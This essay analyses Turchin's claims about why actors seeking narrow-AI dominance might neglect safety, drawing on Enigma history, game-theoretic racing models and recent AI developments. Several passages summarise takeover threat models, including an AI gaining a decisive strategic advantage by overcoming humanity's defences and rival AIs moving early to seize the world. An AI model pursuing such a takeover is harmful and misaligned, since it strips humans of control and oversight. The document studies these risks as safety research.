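# Motives in the competition for narrow-AI dominance and their effect on safety investment

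## Narrow AI, dominance and the claim about motives

States, companies and smaller groups compete for advantage in particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as choosing military targets, breaking into computer networks and breaking codes. A large enough lead in one of these uses can give a competitor power over its rivals. The competitor's reasons for wanting that power may affect how much it spends on AI safety, both during the competition and after winning. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin (2018) expected the winner to pursue the interests of a nation or a sect and to go on underrating the dangers of AI, but still to take control of everyone else's AI projects.

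### Basic terms

Narrow AI is AI that is strong in one field or task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) includes a scale on which a system is competent if it outperforms more than half of people and superhuman if it outperforms all of them. On this scale, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. AlphaFold, a more useful example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

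General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. A single such system could win strategy games, diagnose diseases, analyse poetry and help improve its own software. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The definition doesn't require any particular level of skill. Bengio and colleagues call these systems' abilities "jagged" because a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

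Narrow-AI dominance means leading rivals in one or more uses of AI by enough to gain power over them. Turchin's historical example is the bombe, the electromechanical machine Alan Turing built to attack the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Its only function was to generate and test guesses about the code, and it let the Allies read messages the Axis powers believed to be secret.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the idea around an AI that could achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). Writers on AI competition now apply it to states too. A state might hold such an advantage if it could find and disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could respond. Sotala added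 the term major strategic advantage for a smaller lead that still poses a catastrophic risk to human society, defining a catastrophe as ten million or more deaths. For example, a state that could shut down a rival's electricity and water by cyberattack, but could not stop the rival's missiles, would be unable to take control of the world but could still do enormous harm or win large concessions by threatening to.

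The difference matters here because Turchin writes about takeover but concedes that most of the routes he describes lead only to a major advantage. The belief that powerful AI will bring a decisive advantage is common enough that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats it as part of a school of thought. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions this belief because very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals who have today's systems but not against rivals who are only slightly behind.

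Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that an actor spends on testing, oversight and research that make AI less likely to cause harm. In a routine example from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a travel agency's chatbot might give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. The agency, or the company that supplies the model, can pay for extra training to prevent this. Safety investment is harder for the leading laboratories because serving customers, making models stronger and making them safer all require the same chips (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Delay is also a form of safety investment, since a laboratory that develops more slowly has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of ability.

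### Turchin's three claims

Turchin's article is mainly about a plan to use a lead in narrow AI to set up worldwide surveillance and stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous and does not recommend it. His three-sentence passage on motives is part of his account of what could go wrong.

First, he claims that someone who tries to take over the world with narrow AI will probably do so to serve "some limited set of nationalistic or sectarian goals" rather than to prevent dangerous AI. A nationalistic goal is to make one's own state stronger or safer than its rivals. A sectarian goal is to advance a group bound by creed or loyalty, such as a religious movement or a ruling faction, over everyone else. Second, he claims that people will continue to underestimate the problems of AI safety even after the takeover succeeds. Third, he claims that the winner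 will nonetheless impose control on other AI projects, because the takeover will have made the power of narrow AI obvious.

Turchin joins the first two claims with "and thus". He infers the neglect from the motive, and the passage contains no other argument for it. But a nationalistic government could fear an uncontrollable AI as much as anyone, since such a system would threaten the nation too, and it might fund safety to serve its own ends. The inference needs a further reason why actors with such goals misjudge the danger, or why they see it and accept it.

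The third claim softens the second less than it may seem to. A winner could use its control over other AI projects to stop dangerous work, but it could also use it only to suppress rivals while its own projects went unchecked. Turchin argues that the resulting world government may fail to foresee new dangers unless it has more advanced AI, which it would then face the problem of controlling again.

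Other parts of the article support the claim about motive. Turchin expected the winner to be the secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency (NSA) or a body within the Chinese government. Such an agency has money, data and access to weapons, and it can use published research without publishing its own. He adds that a nuclear superpower already wants to dominate the world, or at least to stop others from dominating it, so a winning agency would almost automatically have a national goal. The argument is weaker for sectarian goals, because he also thought that only the United States and China had the resources and determination for the project, and a sect or faction would first have to take control of one of those states.

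His warning about corruption describes one way that could happen. Turchin writes that people with selfish goals can corrupt a government, even that of a superpower one might imagine as rational and conservative. Such people willingly take risks, keep the profits and leave the losses to the public. The extreme case is the "mafia state", a government wholly immersed in corruption, whose main goals are its own survival and near-term profit. He worries that such a short horizon leads to poor strategic decisions. It would presumably also lead to low spending on safety, where the cost comes now and much of the benefit comes later, although he does not draw that conclusion himself.

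### Why commercial goals belong in the comparison

The passage leaves out the commercial goal of winning profit, customers or market position. Turchin had some reason to give companies little attention in 2018. He put the NSA's budget at around 10 billion dollars and its staff at around 40,000, and he observed that secret services had historically been ahead of civilian organisations in processing data.

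Companies now build the leading systems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, whereas Turchin had imagined a secret agency that drew on civilian research and stayed ahead of it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government's own codebreakers already knew about the weaknesses.

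An account that covered only nations and sects would therefore miss the organisations that own some of the strongest code-breaking tools known to the public. Their motives are not purely commercial, as an organisation with a commercial goal can also serve a national one. In the same statement, Anthropic and OpenAI describe consulting closely with the government over what to disclose and when, and remark that "American labs are not the only research labs".

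### What "narrow" means now

Turchin based his scenario on the observation that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged. This lag would give a group with narrow AI tools and the resources of a state a short time to act before AGI arrived.

That observation has not held up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* records a clear trend from single-task systems towards general-purpose ones, which can often do a task without special adaptation. General models have since become the strongest in the fields that matter for dominance. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, found it strikingly capable at computer security. They report that this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than explicit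 training. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and judged it a step up from its predecessors. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks.

General-purpose systems also became capable at mathematics and code breaking. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 the leading ones had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one of them a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The weaknesses that the two companies announced in December are in the mathematics underlying cryptography now in use,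 although the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

"Narrow" can still describe a system, such as AlphaFold, or a use, as when an agency uses a general model only for code breaking. It can also describe a lead, because AI abilities are uneven and an actor may be far ahead of its rivals in cyber operations but level with them in everything else. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* had already located the danger in a few "crucial capabilities", which could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. On that view, the danger depends on how strong a system is at the dangerous task, whatever else it can do.

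The change alters Turchin's argument in two places. First, an actor can now acquire a powerful cyber or code-breaking tool as a by-product of building a better general model, without seeking dominance, so having such a tool is weaker evidence of its owner's goals. Second, Turchin favoured narrow AI because it seemed to avoid the problem of controlling a general intelligence, but a general model used for one narrow purpose does not avoid that problem. If its owner neglects safety, the consequences may come during the competition.

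### Three yardsticks for underinvestment

Turchin's word "underestimated" concerns judgement. Underinvestment concerns spending, and to call spending too low one needs a standard.

One standard is the level of safety investment that is best for a single actor, given its goals and what it would lose in a catastrophe. An actor that invests less than this is making a mistake, which is the failure Turchin's word suggests. Another standard is the level that is best for all the competitors together. Each competitor may judge the risk correctly and still spend less than this, because a rival would gain from its caution. The widest standard is the level that is best for everyone who bears the risk, including people outside the contest. Underinvestment in the full sense means investing less than this level.

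Gan works out the difference between the first two in a model of three laboratories racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The model fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so a laboratory can be more cautious only by going more slowly. When each laboratory acts in its own interest, all three put half their computing power into making models stronger and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the three jointly, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 per cent. A racing laboratory will wait another month only if the delay removes about 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. Some of this gap is a hazard externality, the risk that one laboratory's speed imposes on others and that it therefore ignores, but most of it comes from the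 contest for commercial leadership. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario and assumed the racing speed, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

Even the common rule falls short of the widest standard, since it leaves out customers and any losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who acts for all of society. In its baseline case, AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, yet the planner would go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 per cent. Gan's laboratories, acting together, accept a risk of catastrophe about twenty times as high. The two models define disaster and weigh its losses differently, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far apart the second and third standards can be. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world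 economy, and *The Economics of p(doom)* calls the shortfall "colossal".

Competition does not always reduce safety. Tsoy models lesser harms, such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophes. In this analysis, firms that build products on someone else's AI model and compete for the same customers generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. By a different standard, the model's supplier may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides.

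The first two standards are the same for a sole winner, because no competitors remain. But the winner's interest can differ from everyone else's as much as before.

### The steps of the argument

The argument about motives has several steps, some of them unstated. An actor starts with a goal, which may be national, commercial or sectarian, or may be to prevent harm from AI. The goal affects how much effort the actor puts into safety while it competes. That effort affects who gains a lead, because caution takes time and computing power, though carelessness can also cause failures that set an actor back. The leader then has to use its lead to gain control over other AI projects before rivals catch up, steal the technology or sabotage it. Finally, the winner decides how much effort to put into safety once it has that control. Turchin expects this effort to stay low because the winner's goal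 has not changed, but a winner with no rivals left has lost one of its main reasons to hurry.

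## How an advantage in one field becomes power over rivals

A lead in one use of AI gives its holder power over rivals only if the task matters in a conflict and the lead is large enough to overcome the rivals' defences. The holder also has to know that it is ahead and act before the lead fades. AlphaGo fails the first condition because skill at Go has no military use. A code-breaking system could meet all four conditions, although the Allied attack on German ciphers in the Second World War shows how difficult this is even with a large lead.

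### Kinds of advantage

Turchin lists many ways a state could use narrow AI to gain strength. It could read a rival's secret messages, disrupt communications inside the rival's army, plan campaigns better, manufacture military equipment more cheaply or influence the rival's voters. It could also make its own organisations more capable. One of Turchin's examples is Palantir, a data-analysis system that police in New Orleans used to find potential criminals.

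Turchin thought that superiority in code breaking might be enough to win a third world war, because one side could see what the other was doing. He was less confident that superiority in planning would be enough. Programs such as AlphaGo benefit from fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, which wars lack, and he considered a perfect model of the world unlikely without AGI. He concluded that a decisive advantage would probably require several kinds of narrow AI together and might last no more than a year.

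### Overcoming the defences

Sotala (2016) argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that to gain a decisive advantage, an AI need only be good enough at some form of attack to overcome humanity's defences against it, and have the practical skills to sustain itself afterwards. Sotala was writing about an AI that acts for itself, but the same reasoning applies to a state that uses AI as a tool.

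A small advantage may be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says attackers tend to benefit from new technology first because laws and bureaucracy don't slow them down. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. But one successful attack is far from control of the world, and Schneier adds that society usually wins anyway because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system.

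An attack's consequences also affect the attacker. An AI that depends on human-run power plants would gain nothing by destroying civilisation, unless it could run its own. Sotala concludes that an AI's values help determine how much ability it needs, because one that cares about living people has to find a less destructive method, which may demand more skill. If this also holds for human groups, a state that wants to rule an intact and productive world needs a larger and more precise advantage than a group that doesn't care what happens to outsiders.

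In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, the blogger AlexMennen (2017) asked when an AI might gain a decisive advantage without first improving itself. One possibility is that AI becomes better at taking over the world than at programming AI. Another is that an AI could build a more capable successor but chooses not to because it can't ensure that the successor would share its goals.

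AlexMennen thought the first possibility plausible partly because AI was still bad at programming AI. That has since changed, and Infobae (2026) reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers still direct and review much of this work, so the AI isn't improving itself unaided. Still, an actor with a strong tool for one field may now also have one for building better AI.

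The essay's main warning still applies to anyone relying on a narrow lead. Without self-improvement, the AI has a smaller margin over humans, so its advantage is less decisive and more likely to fail when used. It would also gain that advantage more slowly, giving other AIs time to gain their own. Turchin accepts much of this and adds that a smaller advantage makes a takeover riskier and possibly more violent.

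### The Allied attack on Enigma

German forces used Enigma, an electromechanical cipher machine, to protect their radio messages. Its rotors replaced each letter with another and turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings, known as the key, and different parts of the armed forces used different keys. At Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, machines called bombes searched for settings that fitted a guess about part of a message. An account quoted in *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* gives Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman and Harold Keen the chief credit for inventing the bombe.

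Ultra was the codename for intelligence from reading the more important enemy ciphers, including some that did not use Enigma. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, by the historian Harry Hinsley (1992), traces its effects campaign by campaign. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read some German messages regularly from the spring of 1940, but British forces lacked the expertise and secure procedures to use them in Norway or France. Ultra began to contribute only in the spring of 1941, eighteen months into the war.

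Codebreaking had its clearest effect in the Atlantic. Bletchley broke the naval Enigma in June 1941, and the British used the messages to steer convoys away from German submarines (U-boats). In the four months to the end of June, U-boats had sunk an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Over the rest of the year the average fell to 120,000 tons, even though more U-boats were at sea. Hinsley cites an estimate that the rerouting saved about 350 ships.

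Good information did not always bring victory. In May 1941 British commanders knew the full German plan for attacking Crete and still lost the island, although the Germans suffered heavy losses. Decrypted Italian messages helped the British sink Rommel's supply ships in the Mediterranean, but such information was of little use once stronger German air power had neutralised the British base at Malta. By March 1943 there were so many U-boats in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer avoid them. The Allies then defeated the U-boats by combining Ultra with more escorts, better radar and aircraft.

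#### How secrecy preserved the lead

The Allies had to hide that they could read Germany's ciphers, because Germany could have ended much of this advantage by replacing them. Polish mathematicians had broken Enigma before the war. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Warsaw held out long enough for the Polish code-breaking bureau to destroy its records and evacuate key staff and equipment, according to *Der Fall Wicher*, an article released by the NSA. Germany had gained access to the Austrian and Czechoslovak bureaus in 1938 but found nothing there that weakened its confidence in Enigma. German cryptanalysts captured near the end of the war still maintained that no one could break Enigma if operators followed their instructions.

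Bletchley had to keep breaking new keys to maintain its lead, because secrecy did not prevent interruptions. On 1 February 1942 the German navy introduced a four-rotor machine for its U-boats. According to Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4*, Bletchley could read none of their messages until the Allies captured new key sheets nine months later. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes that autumn, Allied losses rose sharply. Bletchley broke the new key in December. It had begun reading the German army's North African keys in September 1941, lost them around the start of December and recovered one the following April.

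#### How far it changed the war

The British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work* records Hinsley's view that Ultra was a "war-shortener" that saved at least one year and perhaps two. He rejected the claim that it won the war. Britain survived until the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and the Soviets survived the first German offensives without any, as far as he knew. He thought the Allies would have won without Ultra once the United States had joined the war.

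Hinsley's estimate depends on a chain of events. Without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, which would have delayed the reconquest of North Africa by at least a year. U-boats would have slowed the build-up for the invasion of France, and he thought the Allies might have had to postpone it from 1944 to 1946. By then Germany would have had new submarines, jet aircraft and stronger coastal defences.

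Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley, called this kind of reconstruction difficult, not to say "dubious". He also left open what the Allies would have done with the atomic bomb, which the United States had by the summer of 1945 and which might have ended a longer war sooner. Even on his estimate, one of history's most successful intelligence leads only shortened a war that three great powers were already likely to win, which is well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

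### Whether a leader can know that it is ahead

A state may have a decisive advantage without realising it. Turchin's example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic secret was no longer secret, which made the Americans less certain of their position. Turchin infers that a state would first need a lead in intelligence gathering to find out what its rivals could do.

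Code breaking seems to let a country know whether it is ahead of its rival, because the messages reveal what the enemy knows. Turchin believed that the Allies could probably tell that their code breaking was better, since the Axis powers never mentioned code breaking of their own and did not adopt harder codes. Both parts of this argument are wrong. From January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which Hinsley notes helped Rommel. They also adopted a harder cipher, the four-rotor Enigma. A rival's silence is weak evidence in any case, because a country that has broken its enemy's codes has good reason to keep that secret.

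The Allies did have better evidence about narrower matters. They could compare decrypted messages with aerial photographs, agents' reports and the movements of enemy forces. Before the Normandy landings they estimated the number, identity and location of the 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered in the fighting. One concerned the exact position of the 21st Panzer Division, and it was decisive in the failure to capture Caen in the first two days. Locating an enemy's divisions is also much easier than establishing that the enemy has no secret means of striking back.

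Published tests now make it easy to compare AI models that are on sale, but they reveal little about the stronger models that laboratories have not released, and even less about secret government systems. A state that leads on every public test could therefore misjudge its position. Turchin warns that an attempted takeover based on such a mistake could start a world war.

### Why a technical lead may not decide the outcome

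In most wars, a state commits only part of its resources to a political aim and stops when its losses become too great, so the better-equipped side can lose. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan, but in 2021 it withdrew and the Taliban returned to power. AI could not have supplied the political will to stay, although it might have reduced the casualties and expense. The objection that the better-equipped side can lose is weaker for a state seeking world control, which would presumably commit far more of its resources. Its rivals would do the same, because they would be fighting for survival.

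A deeper objection comes from *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), which compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and works together with other inventions. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change military power slowly, through many separate uses and through the productivity of the whole economy. The British fleet had radio in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

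Ding and Dafoe use Russia to show that pioneering a technology is not enough to gain a military advantage from it. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904 and had advanced electric mines, but Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skill to protect its radio messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders, and they took 100,000 Russian soldiers prisoner. Russia did much better with submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that the weak electrical industry was to blame rather than general backwardness or a conservative military, though they acknowledge the limits of a single case.

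Jeffrey Ding later extended the argument to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the 1980s Japan dominated important parts of consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it trained enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to use. He thinks it is well placed to do the same with AI and that its policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China.

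Reviewers raised several problems with Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in hindsight unless someone can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can estimate this from the range of patents that mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. Their question matters most here because a shortage of skilled people slowed the spread of electricity, and AI can now do some skilled work itself.

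AI may therefore spread faster than electricity did. Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The American military was already using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, in its war with Iran in 2026. This is consistent with their view, since they expected some early uses, but it shows that an important use can arrive decades before the full transformation.

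Tannenberg also partly supports Turchin. Russia's weak industry left its messages exposed, but Germany's ability to read them turned this weakness into a disaster within days. A narrow advantage can win a battle quickly when the rival's defences are poor, but holding power over many rivals for years requires the broad industrial strength that Ding describes.

### How long a lead lasts

Turchin gives no calculation for his estimate that a decisive advantage might last at most a year. Recent evidence suggests that a lead in general AI ability may be even shorter. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The cost can fall even faster. Scoring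 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

These figures measure how quickly an ability becomes cheap once someone has built it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, better show how soon others can have it without the leader's permission. The best are Chinese and some months behind the strongest models on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released in December 2026, passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much. For some attacks, ten attempts with the cheaper model could be more useful than one with the better model.

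Distillation helps developers that are behind catch up. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it can copy abilities without seeing how the stronger model works. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Sources disagree about how much it helped. An American official told Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

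Distillation works only if the follower can obtain the leading model's answers. Rivals can learn from a company's best model if the company sells access to it, but not from a model that an agency uses in secret. For example, the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 were unreleased, although rivals learned from the announcement that there was something to find. Rivals can also get secrets from spies and departing employees.

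Faster progress also shortens leads. A laboratory with twelve unpublished discoveries is a year ahead in a field that produces one a month. If the field speeds up to ten a month, the same twelve put it about five weeks ahead. The laboratory may be able to do more in those five weeks than it once could in a year, but governments, armies and factories don't necessarily speed up with it.

A short lead creates pressure to use it. Sotala describes two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Because the other may move first, each has a reason to act as soon as waiting would lower its overall chance of success, even if that chance is already slim. Rival states with shrinking leads would face the same choice, and thorough testing before use would be one of the easiest delays to cut.

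If the leader sells its general model, its lead will probably not last long enough for a takeover. A few months could be enough for a serious attack, but Turchin's winner also has to build a worldwide surveillance system before its rivals recover. A secret lead in code breaking or cyber operations could last for years, as the Allied lead in code breaking did, if the victims don't know they need better defences and the leader keeps finding new ways in. Private data, access to a rival's networks and a trained organisation are also harder to copy than a model's answers. Large states are the most likely to have these, along with the armed forces and industry to exploit what they learn. That supports Turchin's expectation that a state would win, but the advantage it could hold for years is more likely to be major than decisive.

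## How an actor's goal changes the safety it chooses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of why competitors might cut safety even when they understand the danger. The model explains how a nationalistic or sectarian goal can lead to neglect of safety, a step missing from Turchin's argument.

### The racing model

Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

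Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Suppose a team with capability 0.9 chooses safety of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.7 could choose safety of 0.3, score 0.4 and win. The chance of disaster would then be 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the stronger team had won.

Armstrong and colleagues represent a team's goal by its enmity towards rivals, e. Every team values building a successful AI itself at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of enmity of 0.4, which makes a rival's win 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

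The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Real teams might reach one without calculating it, if each kept reducing its precautions in response to the others.

### How enmity sets the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the gap between them d and the leader's safety s. The follower can win only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be below s − d. Winning is therefore worth slightly less than s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it receives 1 − e with probability s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

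(1 − e)s ≥ s − d

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses d/e, or complete safety if d/e is greater than 1:

leader's safety = min(1, d/e)

This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams that know each other's capabilities. With a gap of 0.2, it produces these outcomes:

| Enmity | Value of a rival's safe win | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
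|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the follower could win only with safety below 0.3, so winning is worth at most 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would overtake, because it could win with safety of almost 0.4 and would get only 0.36 by losing.

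The teams' abilities are the same in all three rows and nobody misjudges the danger, so enmity alone raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 80 per cent. But a leader that is ahead by 1 or more chooses complete safety no matter how great the enmity is, so the model does not support Turchin's further claim that the neglect of safety continues after victory.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the follower had an enmity of 1 and the leader 0.2, the leader's safety would still be 0.2. If those enmities were swapped, the leader would choose complete safety despite its own higher enmity. In a race like this one, the follower's motives matter more than those of the eventual winner, which are the subject of Turchin's argument.

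### More teams and more information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A high μ means ability matters more than corner-cutting, and raising μ always lowers the risk. When μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little.

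More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If μ and enmity are both 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving enmity lowers these figures to 42 and 67 per cent, so with five teams it helps about as much as removing three of them. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

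Models of company races, including Gan's, build on the same mechanism. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. For two teams with enmity of 1 and μ of 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

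A team that knows nothing about either team's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If a team knows it is weak, it has a reason to take risks, but it wins only if the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind, and two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

The order of risk can change at lower enmity. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, public information gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster and private information 78 per cent. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

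### Races between states

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a lead in performance (capability minus safety) makes victory more likely but not certain. The race's decisiveness determines how much a lead helps. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5 and 98 per cent if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety again becomes the smaller of 1 and the gap divided by enmity.

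In both models, higher enmity never makes a competitor more careful, but the models differ on the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their example with enmity of 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that level, luck plays a large part in the outcome, so a state level with its rival gains less by cutting corners. A state far behind also learns from public information that it has little chance of winning, whereas one that has to guess may take risks anyway.

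Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States then put speed ahead of safety. It tested the first bomb in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The project's scientists had judged this improbable by the time of the test.

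Enmity is part of their explanation too, since they presume the United States would have taken less risk if its rival had been Britain rather than Germany. But they also note Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Fear of a German bomb can't explain those later risks.

The Cold War missile race shows how a state can react when it wrongly thinks it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case is better evidence about effort than about safety, because the number of missiles a state builds doesn't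 show how carefully it builds them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's technology can cause a disaster, as it could if both states ran dangerous tests. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine races that unfold over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). The danger depends on how much each state knows compared with its rival, how sharply safety trades off against performance, and the enmity between the states. A state can use a technology now or wait until it understands it better. If enmity is moderate, the state that is behind waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, much as in the earlier models. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it risks using the technology while it is still behind. Catching up then makes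 the race safer, because a state that knows more can get the same performance at less risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to a player's position, although the risk was private rather than shared.

### What enmity means for each kind of goal

None of these papers compares national, commercial and sectarian goals, so applying enmity to those goals is a matter of interpretation. Enmity here is a ratio rather than a measure of hatred. It equals what an actor would lose if a rival won safely, divided by what the actor would lose in a disaster, with both losses measured from its own safe victory. A goal can therefore raise enmity by making defeat worse or by making disaster matter less.

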